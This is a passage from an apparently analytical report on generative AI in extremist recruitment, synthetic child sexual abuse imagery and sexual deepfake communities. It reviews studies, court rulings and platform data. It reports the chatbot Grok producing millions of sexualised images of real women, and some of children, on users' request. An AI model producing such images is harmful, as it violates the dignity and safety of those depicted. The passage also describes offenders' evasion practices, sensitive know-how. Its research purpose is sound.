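Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022), in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, come closer to measuring recruitment. They combined 53 studies of how media use relates to cognitive radicalisation, which means supporting, justifying or being willing to use political violence, and to behavioural radicalisation, which means taking part in it.

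The experiments in the review measured only attitudes. On average, exposure to potentially radicalising material raised participants' attitude scores by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.19, so the true effect could be zero.

Observational studies found stronger links. Taking part in violence had a correlation of 0.23 with passively seeing radical content online and 0.28 with actively engaging with it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Wolfowicz and colleagues consider these correlations fairly large compared with those for other known risk factors for violence. They found no relationship between watching television and radical attitudes.

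The correlations could mean that extremist content leads people to violence, that people drawn to violence seek out the content, or both. Most of the studies measured both at the same time, so they could not establish which came first. The experiments may have found so little because a single viewing in a laboratory differs from months of watching. Wolfowicz and colleagues judge most of the evidence to be of low quality. Their search ended in August 2020, so the evidence predates the recent surge in AI-made material.

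### What extremists make with AI

Studies of extremists' own AI material have mostly described what they make. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, for instance, began with 900 images linked to an anonymous politics board between April and July 2024. A detection program and a manual review narrowed these to 66 distinct images that appeared to be AI-made. Nineteen contained racist elements, 19 were antisemitic and six used Nazi imagery, with some overlap. Forty-six showed recognisable figures.

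We can't tell from these numbers how common AI images were on the board. The researchers took more than 800 of the 900 images from an account on X that reposts the board's material, and whoever chose them may have favored or avoided AI images. The study also didn't record how many people viewed or replied to the images. Image generators have improved a great deal since 2024.

Molas and Lopes (2024), in *Say it's only fictional*, gathered 337 posts, comments and images from far-right spaces on four platforms between late 2023 and summer 2024. Users often worked out as a group how to get the results they wanted from AI. The community was not tied to one organisation or country and took anyone willing to help attack the West's supposed enemies, so learning to make pictures gave newcomers an easy way to take part. But the study searched for discussions that mentioned AI, so it would have missed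 far-right users who had no interest in it, and it did not follow newcomers to see who stayed.

A 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence, Violent Extremism and Nihilistic Violence*, compares how four kinds of extremist use AI: Salafi-jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists including "involuntary celibates", and networks that promote violence for its own sake with little or no ideology. Two of its researchers, Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky, write in VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) that the report found all four using AI to make and edit pictures, but for quite different purposes.

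Jihadist users mostly avoided images of gore, which can trigger moderation, and of human faces, which Salafi teaching forbids depicting. They favoured lions, lion cubs and horses that recalled slogans from Islamic State's official propaganda, and usually added religious chants or other cues so that followers would understand them. Extreme-right users made memes that put mass murderers in "cute" or everyday scenes, such as riding a child's bicycle, dancing or watching sport. Many gave the number of people the murderer had killed. The violent networks with little ideology also widely shared crude AI memes.

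Macdonald and Czerwinsky argue that such banal pictures make extreme violence seem less serious and are harder for technology companies to detect. The second claim is plausible, because a moderation system that looks for weapons, blood or banned symbols will find none in a picture of a man on a bicycle, and a human moderator has to recognise the man and understand the number. Establishing the first would take an experiment, because the researchers studied the pictures, not their effects on viewers.

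An image that looks harmless enough to stay online may also look harmless to the people a group wants to recruit. A follower who sees a lion set to religious music recognises the slogan and knows that whoever posted it does too, but a stranger sees only a lion. Heavily coded images should therefore be better at helping existing sympathisers recognise one another than at winning over people who know nothing about the cause. The murderer memes are less obscure, since many viewers will know the face or wonder about the number. They may get more attention from outsiders, but also from people who simply find them funny or disgusting.

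Some of the extreme-right images drew "many thousands of engagements" on platforms like TikTok, and the 150 jihadist videos that ISD found averaged about 36,000 views. AI-made material can therefore find an audience, but researchers often notice posts because they are popular, and they rarely compare them with similar posts made without AI. One of the few comparisons comes from the participant in the Google-led workshops who recalled how well AI-made anime did. Even a fair comparison of likes would not show whether AI had brought in new people or only entertained existing supporters.

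The differences between the four kinds of extremist also mean that a result for one may not hold for another. A joke that attracts a bored teenager to a violent fandom, for example, may do nothing for a group that wants obedient fighters. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors: Part Two* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) calls for AI safety work that better reflects how each kind uses the tools in practice. A study of recruitment would need to reflect those differences too.

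### How AI skills passed through Boko Haram

The best evidence of how a violent group adopted AI is about people who had already joined. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two rival factions in north-east Nigeria and published the results in July 2026. The interviews help explain how a new skill spreads through an organisation that already has commanders, camps and foreign contacts.

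According to HSToday, former members of the faction aligned with Islamic State said foreign operatives gave repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025. At one session, 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended from across the faction's territory. The trainers supplied laptops and remained available to help afterwards. Former members of the other faction said it had learned from different jihadist contacts.

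Both factions then set up specialist units. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that they had between five and 20 members. The units put questions to AI systems, passed the answers up to commanders and trained others. Contacts outside Nigeria helped them manage paid subscriptions and accounts. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to send their questions through a commander or a unit member. To keep oversight, leaders restricted access to trusted, trained people, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026).

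Here the trainers and commanders trusted each other before AI was involved. Juelich thinks the know-how passed through the same channels that armed groups had long used to share weapons skills and battlefield tactics. This supports the sceptics' view that organisation matters more than content, at least for armed groups that control territory. It doesn't show that a loose online scene needs the same organisation, because learning to use an image generator from a stranger's post takes much less commitment than attending a training session in a jihadist camp.

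There are good reasons to believe the broad account. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and told France 24 that getting people to open up took a lot of trust building. Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 people, speaking to many of them more than once, which makes it easier to notice when a story changes. Members of rival factions described similar arrangements. Graig Klein of Leiden University said the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own research. People who attended a training session are also well placed to know that it happened and roughly how many others came.

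Former members are less able to judge what AI achieved. If a bomb worked better than the last one, a fighter might credit the chatbot when the bomb-maker had improved. Former members may also exaggerate to seem important, or play down their own part. People willing to talk may differ from those who are not. The last interviews took place in mid-2025, so they cannot describe what the factions do now. AI companies could check some of the testimony, since accounts and paid subscriptions leave records.

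There is less evidence beyond Nigeria. In the report, Juelich infers that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because Islamic State shares technical skills across its branches. That is a reasonable guess, but the interviews do not confirm it. In December, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) presented Boko Haram as only the start.

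Skills may also reach extremists from outside their own movements. In a GNET article, *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, Neves (2026) argues that cybercriminals drive the most sophisticated and scalable harmful uses of AI, and that the boundary between them and extremists is eroding. This fits Wells's finding that criminals adopted AI faster than terrorists. If Neves is right, a group could become more dangerous by copying or buying what it needs instead of recruiting experts, and a study that counted only recruits would miss the change.

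In *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. The study deliberately covers operational uses of AI and excludes propaganda, so the count cannot show whether AI-made content drew any of the plotters into extremism, or whether they had support from a group or mainly talked to a chatbot. The count will probably rise as chatbot use grows, even if AI has no effect on how many people plan attacks.

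### What researchers have measured

The evidence gets weaker at each step from production to recruitment, and it is weaker still for AI-made material.

| Stage | Material made without AI | Material made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Large collections of channels, videos and posts | Small samples of images and posts, often chosen because they stood out |
| Engagement | Viewing time, subscriptions and the routes that real people took | Views and likes, rarely compared with similar human-made posts |
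| Recruitment | First comments in banned Reddit communities, and correlations between exposure and violence | No direct measurement |

Russo and colleagues' Reddit study comes closest to measuring recruitment, but it tested personal replies from members. Nobody has run an equivalent test of AI-made content.

The sceptics have the stronger case about large effects, because the YouTube studies found that extremist videos mostly reached people who already wanted them and that slanted recommendations barely changed attitudes. Neither result rules out a small number of extra recruits.

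### A study that would measure recruitment

Researchers cannot ethically show people propaganda for a violent movement and wait to see who joins. If a large video platform agreed to help, they could instead withhold some of it from randomly chosen users, since the platform already decides what to recommend. No one would be exposed to more of it than before.

The study would concern videos that are lawful and within the platform's rules but promote a violent movement. Reviewers would sort them into AI-made and human-made. Users who had just watched a few such videos for the first time would then fall at random into three groups:

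- people who get the usual recommendations;
- people whose recommendations leave out the AI-made videos;
- people whose recommendations leave out both kinds.

Over the next year, the researchers would record who followed the movement's accounts, who clicked on links to its private channels and who took part there repeatedly. They would count a click as engagement and only repeated participation as joining, which would exclude most people who turn up once to argue.

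AI's marginal effect on recruitment would be the difference between how often people joined with the AI-made videos and how often they joined without them. If the rates were the same, AI would have had no marginal effect, however popular the videos were. The third group would show whether extremist videos recruit anyone at all, which researchers need to know to interpret a null result for AI.

Recruitment is so rare that the study would have to be very large. Suppose one user in 10,000 would normally join within a year. If removing the AI-made videos halved that rate, the researchers would need about 470,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If it cut the rate by a fifth, they would need about 3.5 million in each group. Only a large platform could have that many suitable users.

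Even in a large experiment, users assigned not to see the videos could still receive them from friends, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of the effect. If the content works by making a movement look big, its influence would also spread between users, so researchers would do better to assign whole cities than individuals. The platform could not see what happened in a private channel run by another company, so somebody would have to link the two companies' records without exposing thousands of people who had only watched a video.

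A cheaper study could start with people who have already joined. Many platforms let users download their dated viewing histories. Researchers could request these files from people in programmes that help members leave extremist groups, and compare them with files from people of similar age, background and earlier viewing who never joined. The dates would show whether the AI-made videos came before the first contact with the group, which most of the studies in Wolfowicz and colleagues' review could not establish. Even if they did, the videos may not have caused that contact, because someone already drawn to a group may well watch its videos before approaching it.

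## Does synthetic child abuse imagery build offender communities?

People who gather around sexual images of children mostly come for the content, unlike recruits to a violent movement. Synthetic abuse imagery (sexual images or videos of children made or altered with AI) could give them a new reason to gather, or let them get what they want without meeting anyone. Some people hope it will replace images of real abuse. American judges were debating some of these possibilities two decades before anyone could generate a convincing image from a text prompt.

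### What the Supreme Court rejected in 2002

In 1996, the US Congress banned sexual images that appear to show a minor, even if no real child was involved in making them. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult entertainment industry, challenged the ban, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). In 1982, the Court had let states ban sexual images of children mainly because making them harms the children they show. That reason does not cover images made without a real child, so the government argued that virtual images harm children indirectly. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, rejected four versions of this argument.

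- **Encouragement.** The government said virtual images whet the appetites of people attracted to children and lead them to commit abuse. Kennedy called this causal link "contingent and indirect", and wrote that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify banning speech.
- **Grooming.** Abusers might show the images to children to persuade them to take part. Kennedy replied that abusers can also misuse cartoons, video games and sweets.
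- **The market.** Virtual images might keep the trade in real ones alive. Kennedy thought the reverse more likely, since few people would risk prison by abusing children if a legal picture looked just the same.
- **Proof.** Prosecutors might struggle to show that an image was real. Kennedy answered that the government may not ban lawful speech in order to reach unlawful speech.

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but left room for a narrower ban if technology ever let guilty people escape conviction by claiming their images were computer-made. That worry is now less hypothetical. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, discusses this "deepfake defence" in *Harm without limits* (2026) but says such arguments are still limited.

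None of the four arguments concerned groups of offenders. A claim that images help offenders find and teach one another would add a step to a causal chain the Court already considered too weak.

### The law on images and on the tools that make them

Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law against obscene images of minors, real or not. The First Amendment does not protect obscene sexual material. However, the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that people may keep such material at home. It has since made an exception for images of real children, but not for virtual ones.

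These precedents decided the case of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man whom prosecutors accused of making thousands of realistic AI images and sending some to a minor. On 25 August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not prosecute him for possessing the images at home, according to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The ruling covers only home possession of images that show no particular child, and does not protect producing or distributing them. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) reports that Judge John Lee, who wrote the opinion, invited the Supreme Court to revisit its precedents.

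The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, another appeals court rejected a free-speech argument from a man convicted of receiving obscene drawn images, holding that obscenity is unprotected even when the children are fictional. The two decisions don't directly conflict, because receiving an image is a different offence from keeping one at home. Prosecutors can still win cases about making such images. The Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Missouri jury convicted a man of offences that included producing obscene images with AI.

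British law no longer depends on whether a real child was involved. Parliament extended the ban on indecent photographs of children to realistic computer-made images in 1994, and in 2009 it made it an offence to possess certain unrealistic images, including cartoons. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to create such images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The official text still marked this offence as not in force in late August 2026.

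| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Making or sharing an image of no real child | Illegal if realistic; sharing unrealistic images may also break obscenity law | Illegal if obscene |
| Keeping such an image at home | Illegal | Protected under the Anderegg ruling, which binds federal courts in three states |
| Altering a photograph to show an identifiable child in a sexual act | Illegal | Illegal |
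| Having a tool built to make such images | An offence in the 2026 Act, not yet in force in late August | No specific federal offence |

The American column covers only federal law. According to the IWF, 45 states had their own laws against AI-made or computer-edited abuse images by 2025. Defendants will probably now challenge any of these laws that ban keeping wholly synthetic images at home.

The new British offence targets offenders who adapt AI models for this purpose. According to a government factsheet, the Act will not criminalise AI developers, so a company that releases a general-purpose model commits no offence merely because someone else later alters it. Parliament also dealt with groups more directly by extending a ban on possessing guides to child abuse to cover guides to making synthetic abuse images. It also made it an offence to run or maintain an online service with the intention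 of facilitating child sexual abuse.

The difference between the two countries matters for coordination because the Anderegg ruling protects a man who keeps his images to himself, but not one who sends them to somebody else. On its face, this lets the state act once a group could begin to form, while leaving solitary users alone. In practice, solitary use is harder to separate from group activity, because a man who now makes images alone may have learned how from other offenders.

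### Why counting images does not count people

In 2025, IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. Sixty-five percent of the AI-generated videos fell into the most severe of the three categories that British courts use for sentencing, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI.

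The trend depends on what one counts. The number of videos rose by more than 26,000%, but the combined total of videos and still images rose by only 14%, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). This implies that the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that IWF then found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in the whole of 2025, a slightly lower figure than IWF's March report implies. Changes in what people make and where analysts look are more likely explanations for these swings than offender communities shrinking by a third and then more than doubling within eighteen months.

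The counts are also incomplete. IWF's analysts record an image as AI-generated only when its source or embedded data indicates this, so as the images become more realistic, more of them will probably be recorded as photographs. The analysts also cannot see what people keep on their own devices or share through encrypted networks. Anglia Ruskin University notes that in 2023, IWF found 20,254 AI-generated images uploaded to a single forum in one month. That is more than twice the number IWF confirmed from all sources in 2025, but the 2025 figure includes only images that analysts had assessed as realistic abuse.

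Even with a perfect count of images, researchers would know little about how many people were involved. Anderegg allegedly made thousands by himself. One hundred people who each make 80 images and share none would produce 8,000 images without forming a community, while 80 images made by one person could draw 5,000 people to discuss them. To measure a community, researchers would need to know how many different people take part, how many are new, whether they reply to one another and how long they stay.

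The share of videos in the gravest category supports IWF's conclusion that offenders are using AI to make more violent material, but it also doesn't show that members were pushing one another towards worse things. The same people may always have wanted such material and only now be able to make it, or a few prolific makers may account for most of it.

The IWF reports that people on hidden forums discuss how they make the images, while those on the open web more often advertise and sell them. Selling the images does not necessarily build a community, since a seller's customers may never speak to one another. Some hidden forums ban members who try to make such images with company-run AI services, for fear that the companies' records could identify them. These bans are a clear example of a group agreeing on norms and enforcing them, and they suggest that the availability of open-weight models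 matters more to these forums than the rules of mainstream AI companies.

The clearest sign that people can gather around wholly synthetic abuse imagery comes from a police operation in February 2025. The EU police agency Europol supported authorities from 19 countries in investigating a group that distributed imagery made entirely with AI. The authorities identified 273 suspects and arrested 25. In its account of the operation, IWF doesn't say whether the group's members knew one another or had previously belonged to groups that traded images of real abuse.

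### What forum members wrote to one another

The Anglia Ruskin study comes closer to studying communities because it examined what people said to one another. In *Artificial intelligence-produced child sexual abuse material*, Davy and Lundrigan searched English-language text from hidden forums for mentions of AI during 2023. They found 19,951 results across ten forums, including 9,238 posts and 1,021 discussion threads. More than a third of the results came from a single forum. They read a sample of 600 and grouped what they found into themes.

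Only about 1.3% of the forums' 719,358 English posts that year mentioned AI. The true share was probably somewhat higher, since the search would have missed people who discussed the images without using the words "AI" or "artificial intelligence".

Members of that minority readily taught one another. Beginners used shared tutorials, asked experienced makers for advice and worked through common problems with them. Some recent learners then urged others to start. Davy, in a summary for WeProtect Global Alliance, describes a loop in which people see the images, learn to make their own and share the results, which attracts more learners.

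This teaching looks a lot like coordination. It gave beginners a reason to speak up and earned experienced makers gratitude and status. The study shows that AI gave people already on the forums something new to do together. Whether AI also made these communities larger is unknown, because the study did not track when members had joined or whether they stayed longer because of AI.

The loop may also weaken as the tools improve and makers have less to teach. Members needed help in 2023 because the technology was awkward and often produced obvious mistakes. By 2026, the IWF reported that single applications could make the imagery with minimal effort and no expertise. People who need no lessons may still visit a forum for praise, company or to find others who share their interest.

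Some members lost interest when they learned that a picture was not of a real child, and a few asked whether the forum should ban AI images or even discussion of them. This preference for real images could affect who gets into closed groups. According to the British factsheet, exclusive forums often require applicants to supply newly produced abuse images, and offenders may abuse children specifically to meet that requirement. Applicants could get in without abusing anyone if those forums accepted synthetic images, but if the forums insisted on images of real abuse, such images would become more valuable as proof of commitment.

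The study also found that some makers were moving to more severe material. Some said they had lost interest in milder images, and the moderators of one forum had recently opened a separate section for more severe ones. Davy suggests that normalisation and desensitisation may explain the change. That is plausible, and members can infer from a dedicated section that such material is welcome. However, a sample of posts from one year cannot show how many makers followed this path, or whether they would have done so alone.

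The evidence is thinnest on whether offenders consider the material victimless. In their article about the research for Anglia Ruskin University, Simon Bailey and Samantha Lundrigan say that offenders do, but they provide no data, and the study's published findings don't include that claim. If the belief is common, it could help a group grow by giving hesitant newcomers an excuse, much as a respectable source did for the donors in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiments. The excuse would mainly have to ease the newcomers' own consciences, since few outsiders would accept it.

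### The hope that synthetic images replace real ones

The substitution hypothesis is that people attracted to children will use synthetic images in place of images of real abuse, or in place of abusing a child. Kennedy's answer to the market argument was an early version of it. If it is correct, a person who gets synthetic images should view fewer real ones and be less likely to approach a child. Demand for new images of real abuse should fall, and forums should lose the members who came only for pictures.

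Supporters often cite studies of whole countries. *Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic* (Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss, 2011) compared police figures from before and after 1989, when communist rule ended and pornography became widely available. Possessing sexual images of children remained legal for many years afterwards. Reported rapes did not increase, and reported sexual abuse of children fell significantly. Diamond and colleagues note that child sexual abuse also fell in Denmark and Japan, which had long periods when possession was legal. They do not approve of using real children, but suggest that artificial images might serve as a substitute.

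The Czech figures are not enough to support that conclusion. The end of communism changed policing, incomes, family life and people's willingness to report crimes at about the same time as the law on pornography changed. The study had no comparison country that went through the same changes without gaining access to such images. It also compared national totals, so it cannot show whether the people who viewed the images committed fewer offences. The images were mostly photographs made without AI, many of them by abusing children.

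Child sexual abuse has also fallen where possession was illegal. In the United States, David Finkelhor and colleagues found that substantiated cases dropped by about 62% between 1992 and 2010. Something other than legal access must have caused that drop, and similar causes may have contributed to the one in the Czech Republic.

The Anderegg ruling allows a slightly better comparison, because the three states it covers have neighbours with similar economies and police forces. But state laws may still ban possession there, few users will know about the ruling, and images cross state borders easily. Any effect would probably be too small to see in crime figures.

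Research on individuals gives the hypothesis little support, and it doesn't show that everyone who views such images goes on to abuse a child. *Contact Sexual Offending by Men With Online Sexual Offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) combined studies of men caught for online offences, most of them involving images of children. About one in eight had an official record of an earlier contact offence, but in studies that asked the men themselves, about 55% admitted to one. This suggests that official records miss many offences. About 2% were caught committing a new contact offence over follow-up periods of one and a half to six years, so the true rate of new offences was probably higher.

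*Pornography Use and Sexual Aggression* (Kingston, Fedoroff and colleagues, 2008) followed 341 male child abusers for up to 15 years after their release. Men who had used pornography with deviant content were more likely to reoffend, even after accounting for other known risks. This is the opposite of what we would expect if such pornography substituted for offending in this group, though it does not prove that the pornography caused the offences.

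IWF cites surveys by Protect Children, a Finnish organisation, as evidence of harm. In one, 44% of 5,171 people who viewed abuse imagery said it had made them think about seeking contact with children, and 37% said they had sought contact after viewing it. The respondents chose to answer an anonymous questionnaire, so they may not be typical. The survey also wasn't about AI images, and it had no comparison group of similar people who did not view such material. IWF says in its summary that synthetic imagery increases the risk of contact offending, but in the body of its report it says only that it "may".

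A later review, *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025), argues that such images may bring new people into offending, desensitize users to extreme content and weaken their inhibitions. It warns against treating the material as harm reduction. The evidence on whether it reduces or increases harm is poor, but the warning is sensible because wrongly endorsing such images would put children at risk.

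Both sides could also be right about different people. Suppose 1,000 men each have a 2% chance of abusing a child over some period, which makes 20 expected offenders. Suppose also that synthetic images halve the risk for 900 of them and quadruple it for the other 100. The expected number falls to 17, with nine from the first group and eight from the second. If the images instead multiply the second group's risk by six, the number rises to 21. An average can therefore hide a small group of men whom the images make much more dangerous, and nobody knows how large that group is.

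The forums provide more direct evidence against substitution. Members Davy and Lundrigan studied used abuse images they already had to make new ones, and some asked others for more source images. AI gave these people another use for images of real abuse. IWF also often finds synthetic images posted alongside photographs of real abuse, which one would not expect if users were abandoning the photographs.

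### The children whose images people use

Even if substitution worked for some users, it would not help the children whose pictures are used to make the images. Offenders alter ordinary photographs of children they know, and use recordings of past abuse to make new images of the same victims. The IWF describes a woman in her twenties whose abuser recorded her as a young child, and whose likeness offenders still use to make new images. This continues to harm her without any further physical abuse.

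In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of survivors whose abuse had been recorded said they constantly worried about being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said this had happened. Synthetic versions give survivors more images to worry about. Synthetic imagery also affects children with no history of abuse. A study by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol across 11 countries found that at least 1.2 million children said someone had turned their pictures into sexually explicit fakes in the past year.

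Viewers usually cannot tell how an image was made, and investigators cannot tell without spending time on it. Police who check whether the child in a synthetic image exists have less time to look for real victims. These problems remain even if a defender of substitution limits the argument to images made without any real child's likeness and by a model that never learned from abuse imagery.

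## What happened when mainstream tools made sexual deepfakes on request

A sexual deepfake is a fake picture or video, now usually made with AI, that shows a real person naked or in a sexual way without their consent. Until recently, anyone who wanted a convincing one had to learn a difficult skill or find someone who had it, and communities formed around the makers. In the last days of 2025, the chatbot Grok began making a milder kind in seconds for anyone who asked on the social network X. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) use Grok as an example of harm that a product allows "out of the box", rather than harm that depends on skilled people adapting a tool. If these communities exist mainly because the work is hard, people should have had little need for them once Grok could do it.

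### A marketplace for skilled work

In 2018, Reddit banned a community devoted to sexual deepfakes. A website called MrDeepFakes opened a week later, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), and it became the largest public site of its kind. Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected its public pages in late 2023 for *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*. At that time, the site held about 43,000 videos of roughly 3,800 people, and the videos had been viewed more than 1.5 billion times. Of the 1,942 people who appeared most often, 95% were women.

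Making the videos took complicated software, a powerful computer and many pictures of the target's face, so members had a lot to teach one another. The section on creation tools contained 57% of the forum's 8,198 threads. Members wrote guides there, and beginners asked for help.

People who didn't want to learn to make deepfakes could ask someone else to make them. Han and colleagues found 830 paid requests and 411 unpaid ones. About 95% of the paid requests got a reply, usually within a day. About 73% of the unpaid ones did, typically after five days. Sellers advertised an average price of $87.50. Because buyers had to trust strangers to deliver, the site gave badges to some makers. To get one, a maker had to be able to describe how they worked and have an established account with at least three videos and no warnings. Some buyers presented their requests as a service to other members and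 called the makers artists, as did members of the forums that Davy and Lundrigan studied.

The site's rules allowed only celebrities as targets and prohibited scenes of rape, abuse or humiliation. But 14% of the people Han and colleagues looked into fell far short of the site's definition of a celebrity, and searches for violent or humiliating terms returned more than 1,000 videos. One buyer asked for a video of a girl he liked, another asked for a video of his partner, and each got an offer from a seller with a badge. The rules may have done more to make the site seem acceptable than to restrict what people made.

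### Sharing the skill without meeting

Open-weight image models let makers share their work more easily. A maker can train a small add-on to such a model on pictures of one person, and anyone who downloads the add-on can generate new pictures of that person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models tagged "celebrity" on one popular sharing site, downloaded almost 15 million times in total. Of about 2,000 deepfake models they studied more closely, from two sites, 96% depicted women. Some makers said they needed as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a good home computer.

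Each model averaged about 430 downloads, and people could download one without speaking to its maker. One user had uploaded 975 models, while nearly half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Makers received roughly $1,500 in tips in total, so hardly any of them can have made models for the tips. Nobody knows how many of these models people used for sexual images. About 15% had the tag "sexy", but the site prohibits sexual pictures of real people, which gives makers a reason not to label their models as sexual.

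Users of the same site continued to make paid requests by posting bounties, which are rewards for making what they want. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counts 289 deepfake bounties for women and 31 for men. Only 24 of these bounties were openly sexual.

### A request board in early 2026

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that posting about sexual deepfakes rose on three other sites after MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025. One of them is an anonymous board where users post a photograph and ask somebody to make it sexual. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified 16,876 requests in the board's archived threads from 27 January to 8 March 2026. They matched only 23% to a result, but they relied on face recognition and probably missed some matches.

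Because so many requests went unanswered, the people who could fulfil them had a good deal of power. At least a fifth of the 24,105 fakes on the board came from 61 makers who posted under a consistent name, and 17 of them also gave technical advice. Such makers had started the five threads with the most requests. Several set their own conditions. One accepted only requests for fakes of private individuals, the reverse of the rule at MrDeepFakes, and another was more likely to help if told the woman's name and how the requester knew her. Cui and colleagues argue that such demands make requesters more complicit.

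Three-quarters of the requests were for deepfakes of people who were not celebrities. Cui and colleagues conclude that easier tools have shifted the abuse from famous women to people in the users' own lives. That is plausible, because making a deepfake now takes only one photograph. But the older figures they use for comparison come partly from MrDeepFakes, which officially banned deepfakes of private individuals, so some of the difference may be due to the sites' rules.

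Grok had not drawn all users away from the board. The board received nearly 14,000 posts a week during Cui and colleagues' study, compared with about 10,000 a week in Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data for November 2024 to September 2025, though the two teams collected posts differently. However, X had restricted Grok about two weeks before the study started, so some users may have left the board for Grok in early January and returned when Grok began refusing their requests. A count of the board's requests for those weeks would help settle whether they did.

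### What Grok did on X

A user on X can reply to somebody's photograph, mention Grok's account and ask for a change, and Grok posts the altered picture in the same thread. Anyone who opens the thread, including the person in the photograph, can see the original, the request and the result. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok usually refused to make nude images but edited photographs to show people in revealing clothes.

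The main events took less than a month:

- **17 December 2025.** A user in Canada made the earliest successful request that The Quint, an Indian news site, could find in a search of recent posts. By 30 December there were hundreds.
- **29 December.** X offered users a feature for altering real photographs, Newswav reports.
- **31 December.** Elon Musk, who owns both X and Grok's maker, xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Use of the feature then exploded.
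- **8 January 2026.** X limited image-making through Grok's account to paying users.
- **14 January.** X announced technical limits to stop the account from putting real people in revealing clothing.

PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) reports that the trend began with famous people and quickly spread to ordinary users. Some people uploaded photographs from elsewhere just to have Grok alter them.

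The most careful estimate of the volume comes from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). They report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran 525,000 of the images through one AI model that identified women and another that judged whether a picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women.

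Other counts used broader definitions or shorter periods. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 12,995 as sexualised and from that estimated a total of about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That estimate includes images of men and about 23,000 images of children. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives a researcher's figure of 6,700 an hour over one day in early January, a rate that would produce about 1.4 million in nine days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing.

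These figures cover sexualised images in general, not only abusive ones. CCDH included pictures of people in swimwear, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or determine consent. Some of the pictures will have shown invented people, or users who wanted to see themselves in a bikini. Even so, Grok posted roughly 40 times as many sexualised images in nine days as MrDeepFakes had videos after five years. A video takes far more work to make than a picture, and those on MrDeepFakes were usually much more explicit, so the comparison is better evidence of speed than of harm.

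### How governments responded

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations in January. CIR, a group that investigates online abuse, reports in *Grok’d* that Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) records that some bans ended after new safety measures. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

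Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) reports that in June, American authorities seized two domain names used by specialist deepfake sites under the Take It Down Act. The law, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether they are real or made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after someone reports it.

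### Whether the restrictions worked

Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted far fewer images once X required payment. After the second change, it largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

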